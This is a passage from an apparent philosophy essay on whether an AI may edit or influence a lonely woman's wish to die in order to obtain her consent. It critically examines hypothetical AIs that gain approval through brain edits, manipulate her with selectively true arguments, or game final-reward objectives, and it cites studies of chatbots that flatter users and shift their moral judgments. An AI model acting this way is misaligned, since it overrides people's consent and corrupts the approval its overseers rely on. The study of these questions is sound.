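The wish also tended to fade as loneliness eased. Among people whose wish lifted between the first two rounds, the share who were lonely fell from 59 to 40 per cent, compared with a fall from 81 to 79 per cent among those whose wish persisted. Depressive symptoms showed a similar contrast. The figures don't show which changed first, since a better mood may lead people to feel less lonely. But TILDA, the ageing study that collected the data, describes the wish as closely linked with "remediable factors such as loneliness". Much of what looks like natural fading may therefore be ordinary Improvement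 or Treatment, brought about by luck, family or a doctor. If Ines stays alone, her wish is probably less likely than average to fade.

These figures also cover many people whose wish was much weaker than hers. Fairly few people who have sometimes felt they would rather be dead go on to ask for death. According to *Understanding death wishes in later life*, a 2026 review, estimates of how common such wishes are vary mostly because studies use different definitions and questionnaires and ask about different periods. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*, a 2020 Dutch survey, looked for a more settled wish. Of 21,294 people aged 55 or over, 267 had a persistent death wish without being severely ill, and a substantial minority of those said they had had it all their lives. Without intervention, that minority would probably go on wanting to die.

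Suppose, all the same, that the AI applies the Irish figure to Ines. It estimates a 72 per cent chance that after two more bad years she will rate a bad year at +5, and a 28 per cent chance that she will still rate it at −5. The natural-shifts objective then scores her life like this:

- Each of the first two years scores −5, which makes −10.
- Each later year scores 0.72 × 5 − 0.28 × 5 = +2.2.
- After seven years the total is −10 + 5 × 2.2 = +1.

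Death scores 0, so the objective ranks seven lonely years above letting her die, even though those years score −35 by her present outlook. The objective thus gives a forecast of what she will probably want priority over what she wants now. The assumption that she would come to like being alone is generous, but a milder one would give the same result if she lived longer.

If the AI also needs her consent, it has a reason to edit her. The edit would leave the seven lonely years as they were, so they would still score +1, and she would consent to them. If the AI can't find her any friends and the edit isn't bad enough by the standards of her natural outlook, the natural-shifts objective favours Edit over respecting her refusal. As in Derek's case, the AI would be pushing someone into a life for the sake of an outlook they don't have at the time.

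Someone might defend that edit by saying that it only brings forward a change that was coming anyway. The defence doesn't cover the 28 per cent, so suppose the forecast is certain and Ines will want to live in two years' time whatever the AI does. An edit today gives her exactly the outlook she would have reached by then. Carroll and colleagues would still count the edit as influence, because she reaches that outlook two years early. But anyone who judges influence by where it leaves a person would have to say that the edit did her no wrong.

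This is hard to accept. If Ines changed her mind over those two years, it might be because she had met somebody, recovered from an illness, or found that she could live with being alone. An edit today would change her mind without any of this happening. A forecast that her wish will pass is a good reason to ask her to wait, and to ask her again later. She may refuse, since in her own judgment each of those years is worse than death, but asking leaves the decision with her. Improving her life can also take Ines further from her natural course than an edit does, if she would never have met these friends on her own, and few people would think less of her consent for that reason.

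### Limiting how far and how fast

One could use the baseline more modestly, to limit how much an AI changes a person without requiring that it change nothing. Kanwal and Tran propose this in their 2026 paper under the name of bounded influence. They measure the gap at each moment between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy and those expected under a baseline policy, and they set two limits:

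- The gaps, added up over the whole period, must not exceed a budget B.
- The gap at any one step must not exceed a maximum, δ.

The second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at each step. A slow edit that ended far enough from the baseline would therefore break it too.

The baseline could be a person's influence instead of inaction. For an AI that teaches, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor. For Ines, the comparison might be with a good friend who noticed she was lonely. This gives sensible answers, since a friend would introduce her to people and wouldn't operate on her brain. But it works because we already think friends influence each other in acceptable ways, so the baseline can't explain what makes those ways acceptable.

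Suppose we measure Ines's outlook by how she rates a bad year, with a yearly limit δ of 4 and a total limit of 15 over three years. Edit moves her rating from −5 to +5, a gap of 10 each year and 30 in total, so it breaks both limits. Improvement might leave her rating at −5, a gap of zero. But if the AI finds friends for her who come to matter to her, she might dread being alone again and rate a bad year at −12, a gap of 7, which breaks the yearly limit.

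A lasting change also uses up more of the budget every year. Even a gap of 1 would exhaust a budget of 15 after fifteen years, and each renewal gives Ines decades. Designers could set a larger budget for a longer period, but that would also allow larger short-term changes unless the limit on each step prevented them.

The limits may still be useful as a precaution. A small change leaves Ines recognisably herself, and if it is also slow, she and the people around her have a chance to notice and object. But consent is a yes or a no, and a small change can be enough to switch the answer. If Ines had rated a bad year at −1, an edit worth 4 points would have taken it to +3. The gaps would add up to 12 over three years, within both limits, and she would have agreed to go on living in the same empty rooms.

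## Whether the person endorses the change

Ines might have hated even an edit that small, and limits on size don't account for that. A more personal test is whether she endorses the change, meaning she approves of it after thinking about it. People often judge changes in themselves this way. Someone who has come to love running, and is glad of it, rarely minds that her sister nagged her into it.

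### Wanting to want

The best-known account of endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". It distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, from higher-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wanting to stop wanting the drink. Frankfurt compares drug addicts with equally strong cravings. An unwilling addict wants to be rid of his craving, while a willing addict is happy with his and would try to bring it back if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the willing addict acts on a desire he identifies with.

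The philosopher Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on the same idea. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Kanwal and Tran put higher-order preferences in a layer of long-term commitments and identity, above immediate wants and practical goals.

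On these accounts, whether Edit respects Ines depends on what she thinks of her wish to die. If she regards it as an affliction, as many people with depression regard theirs, she resembles the unwilling addict, and removing the wish would give her something she wanted. But if she stands by it as her considered judgment, Edit takes away a desire she identifies with. The second seems more likely, since she refused the renewal and asked to die.

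It also matters whether she approves before, during or after the change. Approval during a change is hard to interpret because the person giving it has already been partly changed. If the AI running the slow implant asks Ines every morning whether to continue, the edits made so far may influence her answer.

Ines could also approve of her new desire to live without approving of how she got it. A pianist may be glad that he loves music and still resent the teacher who hit him when he played badly. Conversely, someone who stopped enjoying bacon after reading about farming may think she was right to read about it but wish she still enjoyed bacon. So an AI that asked Ines on the morning after Edit only whether she was glad to want to live would not learn whether she approved of the implant.

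### Approval that the edit produced

Ines may well approve of the implant too, which is the main problem with relying on endorsement. She now wants to live, and she will go on living because of the edit, so she has reason to be glad of it. If she still objected, the AI could edit that objection as well, because higher-order desires depend on her brain as much as any other desire.

Frankfurt accepted a version of this consequence. He held that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and that the person would then be responsible for what she chose because of it. He may be right about responsibility, but Ines could be responsible for her choice without that choice giving permission to the AI that arranged it.

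Philosophers had met the same problem in debates about paternalism, which Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, defines roughly as interfering with a person's liberty purely for that person's own good. He suggested that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will later see they were right. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed this idea into a general defence of paternalism, with a condition based on actual consent that she claimed was necessary and sufficient to justify it. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, describes the central part of this condition as requiring that the person consent explicitly beforehand, consent explicitly afterwards, or be disposed afterwards to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

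Taken alone, this part of the condition would allow Edit, because Ines consents when the AI asks her at breakfast, after editing her overnight. The AI needn't ask, since a disposition to consent is enough. Carter's full condition is more complex, and Van De Veer compares one clause of it with a case of brainwashing, so the danger was apparent early.

Van De Veer's more basic objection was that a person keeps a right until she gives it up, so it is hard to see how consent on Tuesday could have removed a right that somebody violated on Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, describes another of Van De Veer's examples, in which a gang knocks out a traveller, which stops him from boarding a plane that later explodes. He is grateful that it happened, but the gang still wronged him.

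Chwang defends subsequent consent by separating it from gratitude. He takes consenting to something to mean not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. A graduate student once cited a draft of his and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and said so. Gratitude can also occur without consent. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, the owner can be glad and still demand the price of the bag.

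This distinction would stop the AI from treating Ines's contentment as consent, but it doesn't help if the edit also makes her not mind being edited. Chwang replies that brainwashing is often an extreme case of someone changing her mind. We already have to decide which of a person's conflicting opinions counts, and the one she held before the brainwashing surely counts for more. Some people, such as children raised in a cult, never had an earlier opinion, and for them he says we have to look at what caused the consent. Brainwashing bypasses the person's rational faculties, whereas a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge still uses his own judgment to decide whether he minds. Chwang doesn't say in general which causes are acceptable. He points out that advance consent has the same problem, since brainwashing someone into saying yes beforehand gives no permission either.

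His reply is convincing, but it means that approval can't settle the matter without a theory of which causes of approval are acceptable. Chwang mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal for choosing between a person's opinions, which is to count the decision she made most voluntarily, and perhaps the earlier one if there is a tie. This works well for some of Ines's cases. In Treatment, she decides more voluntarily once the depression has lifted, so her later approval counts. In Edit, she was as clear-headed before as after, so her earlier refusal stands.

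Her consent after Improvement doesn't conflict with her earlier refusal, because the renewal she refused offered her only solitude. So the rule doesn't make her old refusal outweigh her new consent, even though she was as clear-headed before Improvement as after it. After Edit, her two decisions do conflict.

Dworkin's idea of a wager helps explain why approval after an edit is such weak evidence. A parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will later approve. The child may instead grow up to think the restrictions were pointless, so if he thanks his parents, that is some evidence that they were right. An AI with a good enough implant can guarantee the person's approval, so the approval is no evidence that the edit was right.

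The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* also includes a safeguard for interfering with people whose decisions are substantially impaired. If the man on the unsafe bridge condemns his rescuer, the rescue was still justified as long as nobody knew he would object, but interfering again would be wrong. A doctor who treated Ines during a severe depression could follow this rule by stopping if she later complained. An AI that edits her will never hear a complaint, so the rule would let it go on editing her before every renewal.

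Chwang also accepts that some matters need stricter rules. He thinks that in sex, a refusal at the time typically outweighs consent given before or afterwards. Changing what a person wants seems at least as intimate. If that is right, Ines's refusal of an edit would be decisive even if everyone knew she would be grateful for it.

### Dax Cowart

In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. Cowart, who was 25, lost his sight and most of the use of his hands. For more than a year, doctors gave him extremely painful treatment for his burns while he repeatedly asked them to stop and let him die. A psychiatrist, Robert White, judged him competent to make that decision, but the doctors continued the treatment.

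Cowart later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy. He also maintained that his doctors should have let him refuse treatment. He said that even knowing how well his life would turn out, he wouldn't want anyone to force him through it again.

Cowart was glad to be alive but disapproved of how he had been kept alive. An AI that judged success by whether people ended up glad to be alive would count his treatment as a success and ignore his complaint. Some other patients do thank the doctors who treated them against their will, and Cowart couldn't speak for them. But his case shows that a person can be sincerely glad of a result without retrospectively consenting to the treatment that produced it.

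His judgment is also more credible than Ines's approval after the edit, because nobody arranged for him to reach it. If his doctors had been able to edit him, they could have removed his objection along with his wish to die, and medical students would now study his case as an example of a patient who was grateful for treatment.

In a published conversation with the law professor Robert Burt in 1998, Cowart said that he had wanted to die because nobody was controlling his pain. If so, his wish depended on the uncontrolled pain, and better pain relief might have changed his mind while leaving the decision to him.

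### Letting the last outlook decide

Carroll and colleagues show how the same problem arises when an AI tries to maximise approval. One of the objectives they compare is the final-reward objective, which scores every step by the outlook the person has at the end:

Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here θ_H is her final outlook, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The objective has a sensible motive, since people tend to refine their wants over time and so judge best in retrospect. But it doesn't account for the possibility that the AI chose the outlook she judges from.

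In the example of Ines's three years, editing alone leaves her with the edited outlook, which rates those years at +15. Improving her life leaves her with her old outlook, which rates them at +1. Editing therefore scores 14 points higher under the objective. Doing both scores highest, at +17, but once the AI has edited her, finding her friends adds only 2 points. If that took much effort, the AI would have little reason to do it.

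The AI could even leave Ines miserable for three years and edit her only on the last day. The final-reward objective would score all three years by her final outlook, at +5 each, so the total would still be +15. Scoring each year by the outlook she had at the time would give −15. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence, and in this case a last-day edit can offset any amount of earlier misery in the score.

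Another comparison is the case of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the AI scores each showing of the theories by Bob's outlook at the time. It loses 100 points on the first showing and regains them on the second, so its total is positive only from the third. Under the final-reward objective, its total is positive from the first showing, because Bob has become a believer by the time he judges it.

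Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective. People compare finished answers, and the training rewards the ones they prefer. Without special precautions, a chatbot may learn to win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

### A limit on regret

Kanwal and Tran's 2026 framework uses endorsement as a limit on what the AI may do, while the AI pursues an estimate of the person's well-being. The limit is

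D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's outlook at the end, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D_refl is high if she would look back and prefer some readily available alternative. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure it, so suppose it is the number of points by which the best alternative beats what actually happened, according to her final outlook.

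After editing alone, Ines rates her three years at +15, but she would have rated Improvement at +17, so her dissatisfaction is 2. After Improvement, she rates what happened at +1. By that same outlook, death would have scored 0 and editing −15, so her dissatisfaction is zero. With a tolerance below 2, the constraint forbids editing alone and allows Improvement, which is a better result than the final-reward objective produces.

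But the AI can easily get round this constraint, because the edit counts against it only if edited Ines objects. It could edit her and find her friends as well, which would score +17 and leave her with nothing to regret. It could use a slightly stronger implant that made her rate a bad year as highly as a good one. If there were no friends to be found, edited Ines would judge editing alone to be the best available option, and her dissatisfaction would be zero.

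Kanwal and Tran use the fixed end point for simplicity, but they mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. If that period began before the edit, the old Ines's judgment would also count, and she gives editing alone −15.

Kanwal and Tran also limit how far the AI may move a person's preferences, which would stop a large edit. Their inner coherence constraint, which limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, counts in favour of Edit, because Ines's wish to die conflicts with her attachment to living and deleting the wish ends the conflict. Another constraint forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate, but Edit doesn't change those beliefs. The most promising constraint requires the AI to preserve a person's options, including her capacity to develop new preferences, when it is unclear what she wants. Removing a wish so thoroughly that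 it can't return would seem to violate this, though Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this requirement.

### Approval and regret among chatbot users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how approval works in practice. The study used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300.

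The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these effects got a thumbs up more often than average.

Ratings differed more where there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot wrote for them, and many regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with distorted actions like these well below average. Others had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed. Most of these users kept believing them, and conversations of this kind got above-average ratings.

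Part of this contrast comes from the method, since the researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. They also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed regret that came weeks later. Nor could they know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Even so, the pattern fits the worry about editing. Someone who sends a message that doesn't sound like her can still judge it by her own standards, but someone whose picture of the world has changed judges the conversation by the new picture. Edited Ines is in the second position. Her approval would look like a satisfied user's, so a company that trained its AI on ratings would reward the edit.

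Sharma and colleagues also tested a model used to score answers during training, which had itself been trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. So the scores didn't strongly favour such answers, as raw ratings might have, but they didn't reliably screen them out either.

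### Asking how the approval came about

Dworkin saw that a person's approval could itself result from manipulation. He required "procedural independence", which means that nobody has undermined her reflection, for example by hypnosis or deception. This requirement excludes an edit to her higher-order desires. It is less clear whether it excludes an edit that removes only the wish to die and leaves her able to reflect as well as ever.

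John Christman proposed a more specific test in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991). A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and inhibiting influences.

This gives plausible results in Ines's cases. She would have resisted the implant if she had watched it work, so Edit fails. She would probably also have resisted the light and scent in Ambient if she had known what they were for. She told the outsider that she would want to live if she had company and work, so she would have had little reason to resist Improvement. If she resisted the drug in Treatment, her depression might count as having inhibited her reflection.

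Christman's test can be too strict, though. Imagine a man whose daughter brings home a dog he didn't want. He notices himself softening and resists that too, but a year later he adores the dog. Few people would say that his love for it isn't his own. Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its history. The man passes that test easily, but Ines might also pass it after the edit, because she could learn exactly what the implant did and still feel at home with the result.

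Alfred Mele, whose story of the two fathers illustrates why history matters, doesn't rely on the person's present feelings. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he says that someone is compelled to have an attitude if, roughly, it arose in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life, she can't shed it, she didn't arrange for the bypassing, and she has no values of her own that would support her identifying with it. Values that someone else implanted in the same way don't count as her own.

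Taken literally, these conditions don't rule out Edit, because Ines's attachment to living was there before the AI acted. But the scientists in the story of the two fathers also erased competing values, and this seems to be part of what they did wrong. So the conditions should apply to attitudes that somebody has removed as well as those they have put in. Edit then fails if Ines never asked to have her wish to die removed and can't get it back by thinking about her life.

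### Saying in advance

Mele makes an exception for people who arrange their own bypassing, which suggests asking Ines before anything happens. She could state her meta-preferences, her preferences about how her preferences may change. She might allow introductions to new people but forbid implants, or ask to have her wish to die removed if it ever became an affliction.

Carroll and colleagues list the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their model. The model lets Ines object to an action, as she did when she took a point off for the edit. They suggest also letting people score the transition from one outlook to another. Ines could then object to ceasing to mind solitude while she is still alone, whether the cause is an implant, a vapour or a scent. She would have to word this objection carefully, or it would also lower the score for coming to terms with solitude without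 any intervention.

An advance statement has an advantage over later approval, because the edit can't have produced it. It also needn't bind Ines to her earlier wishes. If she says only that nobody may act on her brain without asking her, she remains free to change her mind about dying. Carroll and colleagues discuss an objective that does bind people to their earlier wishes, by scoring everything according to the person's first outlook. A therapy chatbot with this objective might learn what a man called Charlie wants when he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourage those habits even if he would have come to question them.

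But her earlier self can be wrong about methods too. Ines might forbid antidepressants while she is depressed, or because of something she read forty years ago about drugs that nobody uses any more. The AI can also influence her advance statement, for example by starting to adjust the lights in her rooms a month before asking what she thinks of implants. The statement is worth most if she makes it before the AI has any stake in the answer, and if she can revise it later with independent help.

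Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preference" differently. Their five constraints are normative choices they propose for AI systems in general, and the person may not have stated or accepted any of them. If designers chose the constraints for Ines, she might never have been asked whether she minded an edit.

### The power to correct course

The researcher Nora Ammann thinks the difference may lie in how much control a person has while their values are changing. Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley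 is obsessed.

Daniel, Elsa and Finley may all approve of the result, but Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Daniel determined the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. The cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so, even if she joined freely. Finley's case is mixed. They could have stopped watching, but they never set out to like jazz, and the algorithm served the company's interests and may have exploited their psychological weaknesses.

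Ines in Improvement is somewhere between Daniel and Finley. She wants company, she has to make an effort, and she can turn down invitations. But the AI chose the people she meets, and did so because it needed her consent. She would be closer to Daniel if the AI told her its aim and let her choose whom to meet. In Edit, she has no chance to correct anything.

The slow implant is harder for this account to exclude, because it has a working switch and removes only Ines's motive for using it. To exclude it, the power to correct course must include the ability to judge the change from a standpoint the change hasn't altered. Ines could do that if the implant stopped from time to time and its effects wore off before she decided whether to continue.

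A demand for continuous control would also rule out some changes that seem fine. A person can't stop an operation on her halfway through, but she might reasonably choose one that would permanently relieve her depression. Ammann accepts that the standard will exclude some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful, and thinks the protection is worth it. For Ines, one could allow an exception if she chose the operation beforehand with a clear understanding of it, because her advance approval would then take the place of the power to stop.

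### When friends are the judges' makers

Improving someone's life also changes the person who judges the improvement. After a year, Ines loves some of the people the AI introduced her to. If asked whether it should have introduced them, she will think of them and say yes. She could hardly say anything else, just as a devoted father can hardly wish that he had never met his child's mother. So someone who considers improvement and editing equivalent can argue that each produces its own approval, and that we should trust that approval equally in both cases.

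We should give her later approval little weight in either case, but Improvement can be justified without it. By her old outlook, Improvement was already better than death, and editing alone was not. If the AI had also asked whether it might look for company for her, and had told her that it hoped she would change her mind, she could have approved of the method in advance too. Her later gratitude would then agree with a judgment she had made before the friendships could influence it.

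This defence doesn't work if Ines regards her life as complete. She then originally considers even a good year worse than death, and approves of having met her new friends only once she has come to love them. Her endorsement is like that of someone the AI has edited. One may still feel that she has learned something about her friends that makes them worth staying for, whereas an edit would have taught her nothing, but that difference concerns what changed her mind rather than whether she approves.

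## Whether the change answers to reasons

In Improvement, Ines changes her mind because of people she likes and work that others need done. These are reasons to stay alive, and her new wish to live is a response to them. In Edit, the AI installs the same wish without giving her any reason for it. If this is the important difference between the two routes, it would explain why Ambient seems wrong even though it works through her senses, and why an edited Ines's approval counts for so little.

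An attitude is reasons-responsive if it would change when the reasons for it changed. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow gives the example of kindness. When we admire someone for helping a person in need, we assume she wouldn't have felt the same urge if the person had needed nothing. A drug that filled her with love for everybody might make her help either way, and then her help wouldn't be a response to need. Sparrow adds that a drug would have to be very good to make people brave only when their cause was just.

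### Undoing the improvement

This suggests that we test Ines's wish to live by imagining a change in her reasons while her brain is left alone. If her friends moved away and her work ran out, Ines in Improvement would have to reconsider whether she wanted to live. Edited Ines has no friends or work to lose, so we have to ask instead whether finding company or going without it would affect her wish to live. It isn't enough to ask whether her wish to die would return if the AI undid what it did to her, because that wish might also return if somebody switched off the implant, and the implant was never her reason for living.

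In the earlier scoring of her reasons, her attachment to life counted 8 in favor of living, while solitude counted 5 against, having nothing to do 4 against, and tiredness 2 against. Suppose the implant reduces the weight of solitude to zero.

| Ines's situation | Total without the edit | Total with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, nothing to do | −3 | +2 |
| Company, nothing to do | +2 | +2 |
| Company and work | +6 | +6 |
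| Alone, with work | +1 | +6 |

The edit stops gaining or losing company from affecting the total, which would otherwise change with every change in Ines's life. Edited Ines therefore has little motive to look for friends and will probably stay alone.

An implant could also delete the wish once and leave her ability to respond to her circumstances intact. But she would wake up in the same rooms to the same empty day, and might want to die again within weeks. To prevent this, the AI would have to repeat the edit or permanently stop her from responding to her solitude. If the AI needs only her consent, though, a brief edit on the morning of the renewal is enough, because consenting once adds decades to her life. So it also matters whether she is responding to the life she is agreeing to when she consents.

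People may disagree about whether passing this test is a good thing. One of Ines's new friends might be alarmed that she could want to die again if she were bereaved, and think an implant would at least keep her safe. Another might answer that the coming century could be terrible, and that Ines needs to be able to notice if it is. The second friend is right about consent, but the first has reason to worry that Ines's desire to live is fragile. The AI can make it less fragile by giving her more to live for. In the table, Ines can lose her company and still want to live if she also has work.

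Her wish to live can also outlast the reasons she first had for it. If a year among friends teaches Ines that she can enjoy an evening by herself, she may stay content after they leave, because she still has what she learned. So the test requires only that losing her friends would carry some weight when she thought about whether to go on, even if her wish to die wouldn't come back.

### Three theories of manipulation

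Many people would call Edit manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most theories fall into three rough groups:

- Manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine.
- Manipulation is trickery, which gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Iago does this to Othello.
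- Manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail.

Edit fits the first description best, and the lie about the neighbour who longs to see Ines fits the second. Dependant may be a case of the third. None of the theories covers everything people call manipulation. A guilt trip, for instance, doesn't strictly bypass reason, because its target usually knows what is going on. If we loosen the first theory to include every non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview also counts as manipulation.

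In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition: manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether pressure always works this way.

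Whether Edit counts as manipulation on Noggle's account may depend on whether Ines was right to want to die. If her solitary life gave her good reason to die, an implant that stops her minding the solitude introduces a mistake. If she had better reason to live, the AI can say it corrected one. Philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery disagree about whether the mental state it produces has to be faulty by the influencer's standards or objectively faulty. On the first view, an AI that sincerely thinks Ines is mistaken doesn't manipulate her by editing her. It would be safer to ask whether the AI interfered with the way she reaches her decisions, since we can answer that without settling whether she should live.

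### Manipulating people with good reasons

Improvement faces a different objection. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that someone can manipulate people using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. She then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. She seems to have manipulated her voters even if the popular policies were right and gave them good reasons to vote for her.

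Gorin also describes a case that is nearly the reverse of Ines's. Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects carefully, accepts them and ends his life. James didn't cloud his cousin's thinking, and the decision was rational given Jacques's beliefs. Gorin concedes that Jacques may have been wrong to treat the absence of God as a reason to die, so Gorin's argument ultimately relies on cases like the candidate's.

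Gorin explains these cases by saying that manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it is good. They will use good reasons when those work best. That could describe Ines's AI. It may have found her friends only because friends were the surest way to get her consent, and it might have used a scent if that had been easier.

We have to ask both whether Ines responds to reasons and whether the AI's influence does, because an AI that is indifferent to her reasons can still give her real ones. As with the validity of her consent, concealment matters more here than motive. The candidate hid plans that most of her voters would have wanted to know about. But if the AI is open about its aim, Ines isn't wrong about her friends, who are her reason for staying alive.

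### Owing someone reasons

Sparrow is replying to the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who support using drugs and other biomedical means to make people more moral. They argue that if moral education leaves people free, biomedical changes to their motives can too. Sparrow answers that a teacher owes the pupil reasons and has to be open to a reply, while someone who alters another person's brain only has to find a technique that works. The teacher has this duty even towards an infant who can't yet argue. Sparrow concludes that teaching and biomedical intervention affect people's freedom differently even if they change the brain in exactly the same way.

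This answers the argument that friendship and implants are equivalent because both work by changing Ines's brain. Sparrow's standard also applies to Improvement. If Ines complains that the guests are dull, the AI will look for better ones. She might also tell it that she has thought the matter over and her life is finished. She could convince a teacher of this, but an AI rewarded only for her consent would use whatever she said to decide what to try next. By Sparrow's standard, Improvement treats Ines as an equal only if she could say something that would convince the AI to stop.

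The contrast is less sharp in medicine. A doctor who proposes a drug owes the patient an explanation, and the patient can argue or refuse. Sparrow accepts that people can sometimes increase their own autonomy by medicating themselves, and he is mainly concerned about people who impose such changes on others. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom requires the absence of domination. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. If that is right, Ines lacks freedom as soon as the AI can edit her at will, even if it never does. She can regain it only if someone takes that power away from the AI or gives her control over its use, so it isn't enough for the AI to choose Improvement out of kindness.

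### True but selected arguments

Suppose the AI only talks to Ines, without editing her or improving her life. Everything it tells her is true and a real reason for living, but it leaves out the reasons against. After some weeks she wants to live, and her wish responds to the reasons she has heard, so it seems to pass the test. But an AI with the opposite aim, also telling her only true things, might have made her surer that she wanted to die.

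Even a single true statement can do this. Gorin imagines a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to give up a treatment she is demanding. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, when he could have said 90 per cent do. She decides the treatment is too risky.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about longer conversations. Fifty-three healthy young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After rating each scenario, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. They discussed the scenario itself in four of these chats and something neutral, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats, in the other four.

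The researchers had instructed the first chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, without revealing this. To raise a rating, it stressed points such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences. To lower one, it stressed the person's motives, the pressures of the situation and the chance of putting things right. It was also told to use principles that people could check and to admit uncertainty, so it worked mostly by choosing which considerations to bring up.

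Forty-seven people also completed a follow-up 14 to 16 days later. The chatbot's push for leniency lowered their average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and at the follow-up it was 6.8. The chatbot had also pushed 26 of them to be stricter, and in those cases the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings changed little after the neutral chats. According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be chance. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved didn't change consistently.

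One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for drift by looking at high and low ratings in the neutral rounds. These hadn't moved significantly straight after the chat, so drift probably doesn't explain the immediate effect, though the high ratings had fallen by the follow-up. But the neutral chats weren't about the scenarios, so this check doesn't rule out that discussing a case for five minutes might make anyone's view more moderate, even if the chatbot wasn't pushing. The study is therefore better evidence that a short conversation can change a moral judgment for two weeks than that a chatbot can move it in any chosen direction.

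The claim that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker still. The researchers inferred it because people found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence her and still like it.

Ines's wish to die is surely more settled than a student's opinion of an imaginary manager, but her AI has months to work on it and knows her far better. The AI might argue that every speaker has to choose what to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a good reply to this. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

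The AI in Improvement also selects, because it introduces Ines to the people most likely to win her over. Choosing her friends well changes her life, and she is right to think that it now has more in it, whereas leaving out arguments would give her a misleading picture of a life that stays the same. The AI could still mislead her by asking about the renewal on the evening of a party, or by not telling her that a friend plans to move away. The independent person who explains the renewal to her should therefore also give her the reasons against it. If she changes her mind on hearing them, she was responding only to the AI's selection.

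### Treatment and the ketamine trials

The drug in Treatment isn't a reason to live either, and its first effect on Ines is as arational as the implant's. But while she was depressed, the AI could have filled her house with friends and she would have felt almost nothing. After taking the drug, she enjoys company and music again, so they can count when she thinks about whether to live. Douglas allows that his calming spray might help prisoners in the same way. In the table's terms, depression had reduced the weight of many things Ines cared about, and the drug restores those weights, whereas Edit removes a weight.

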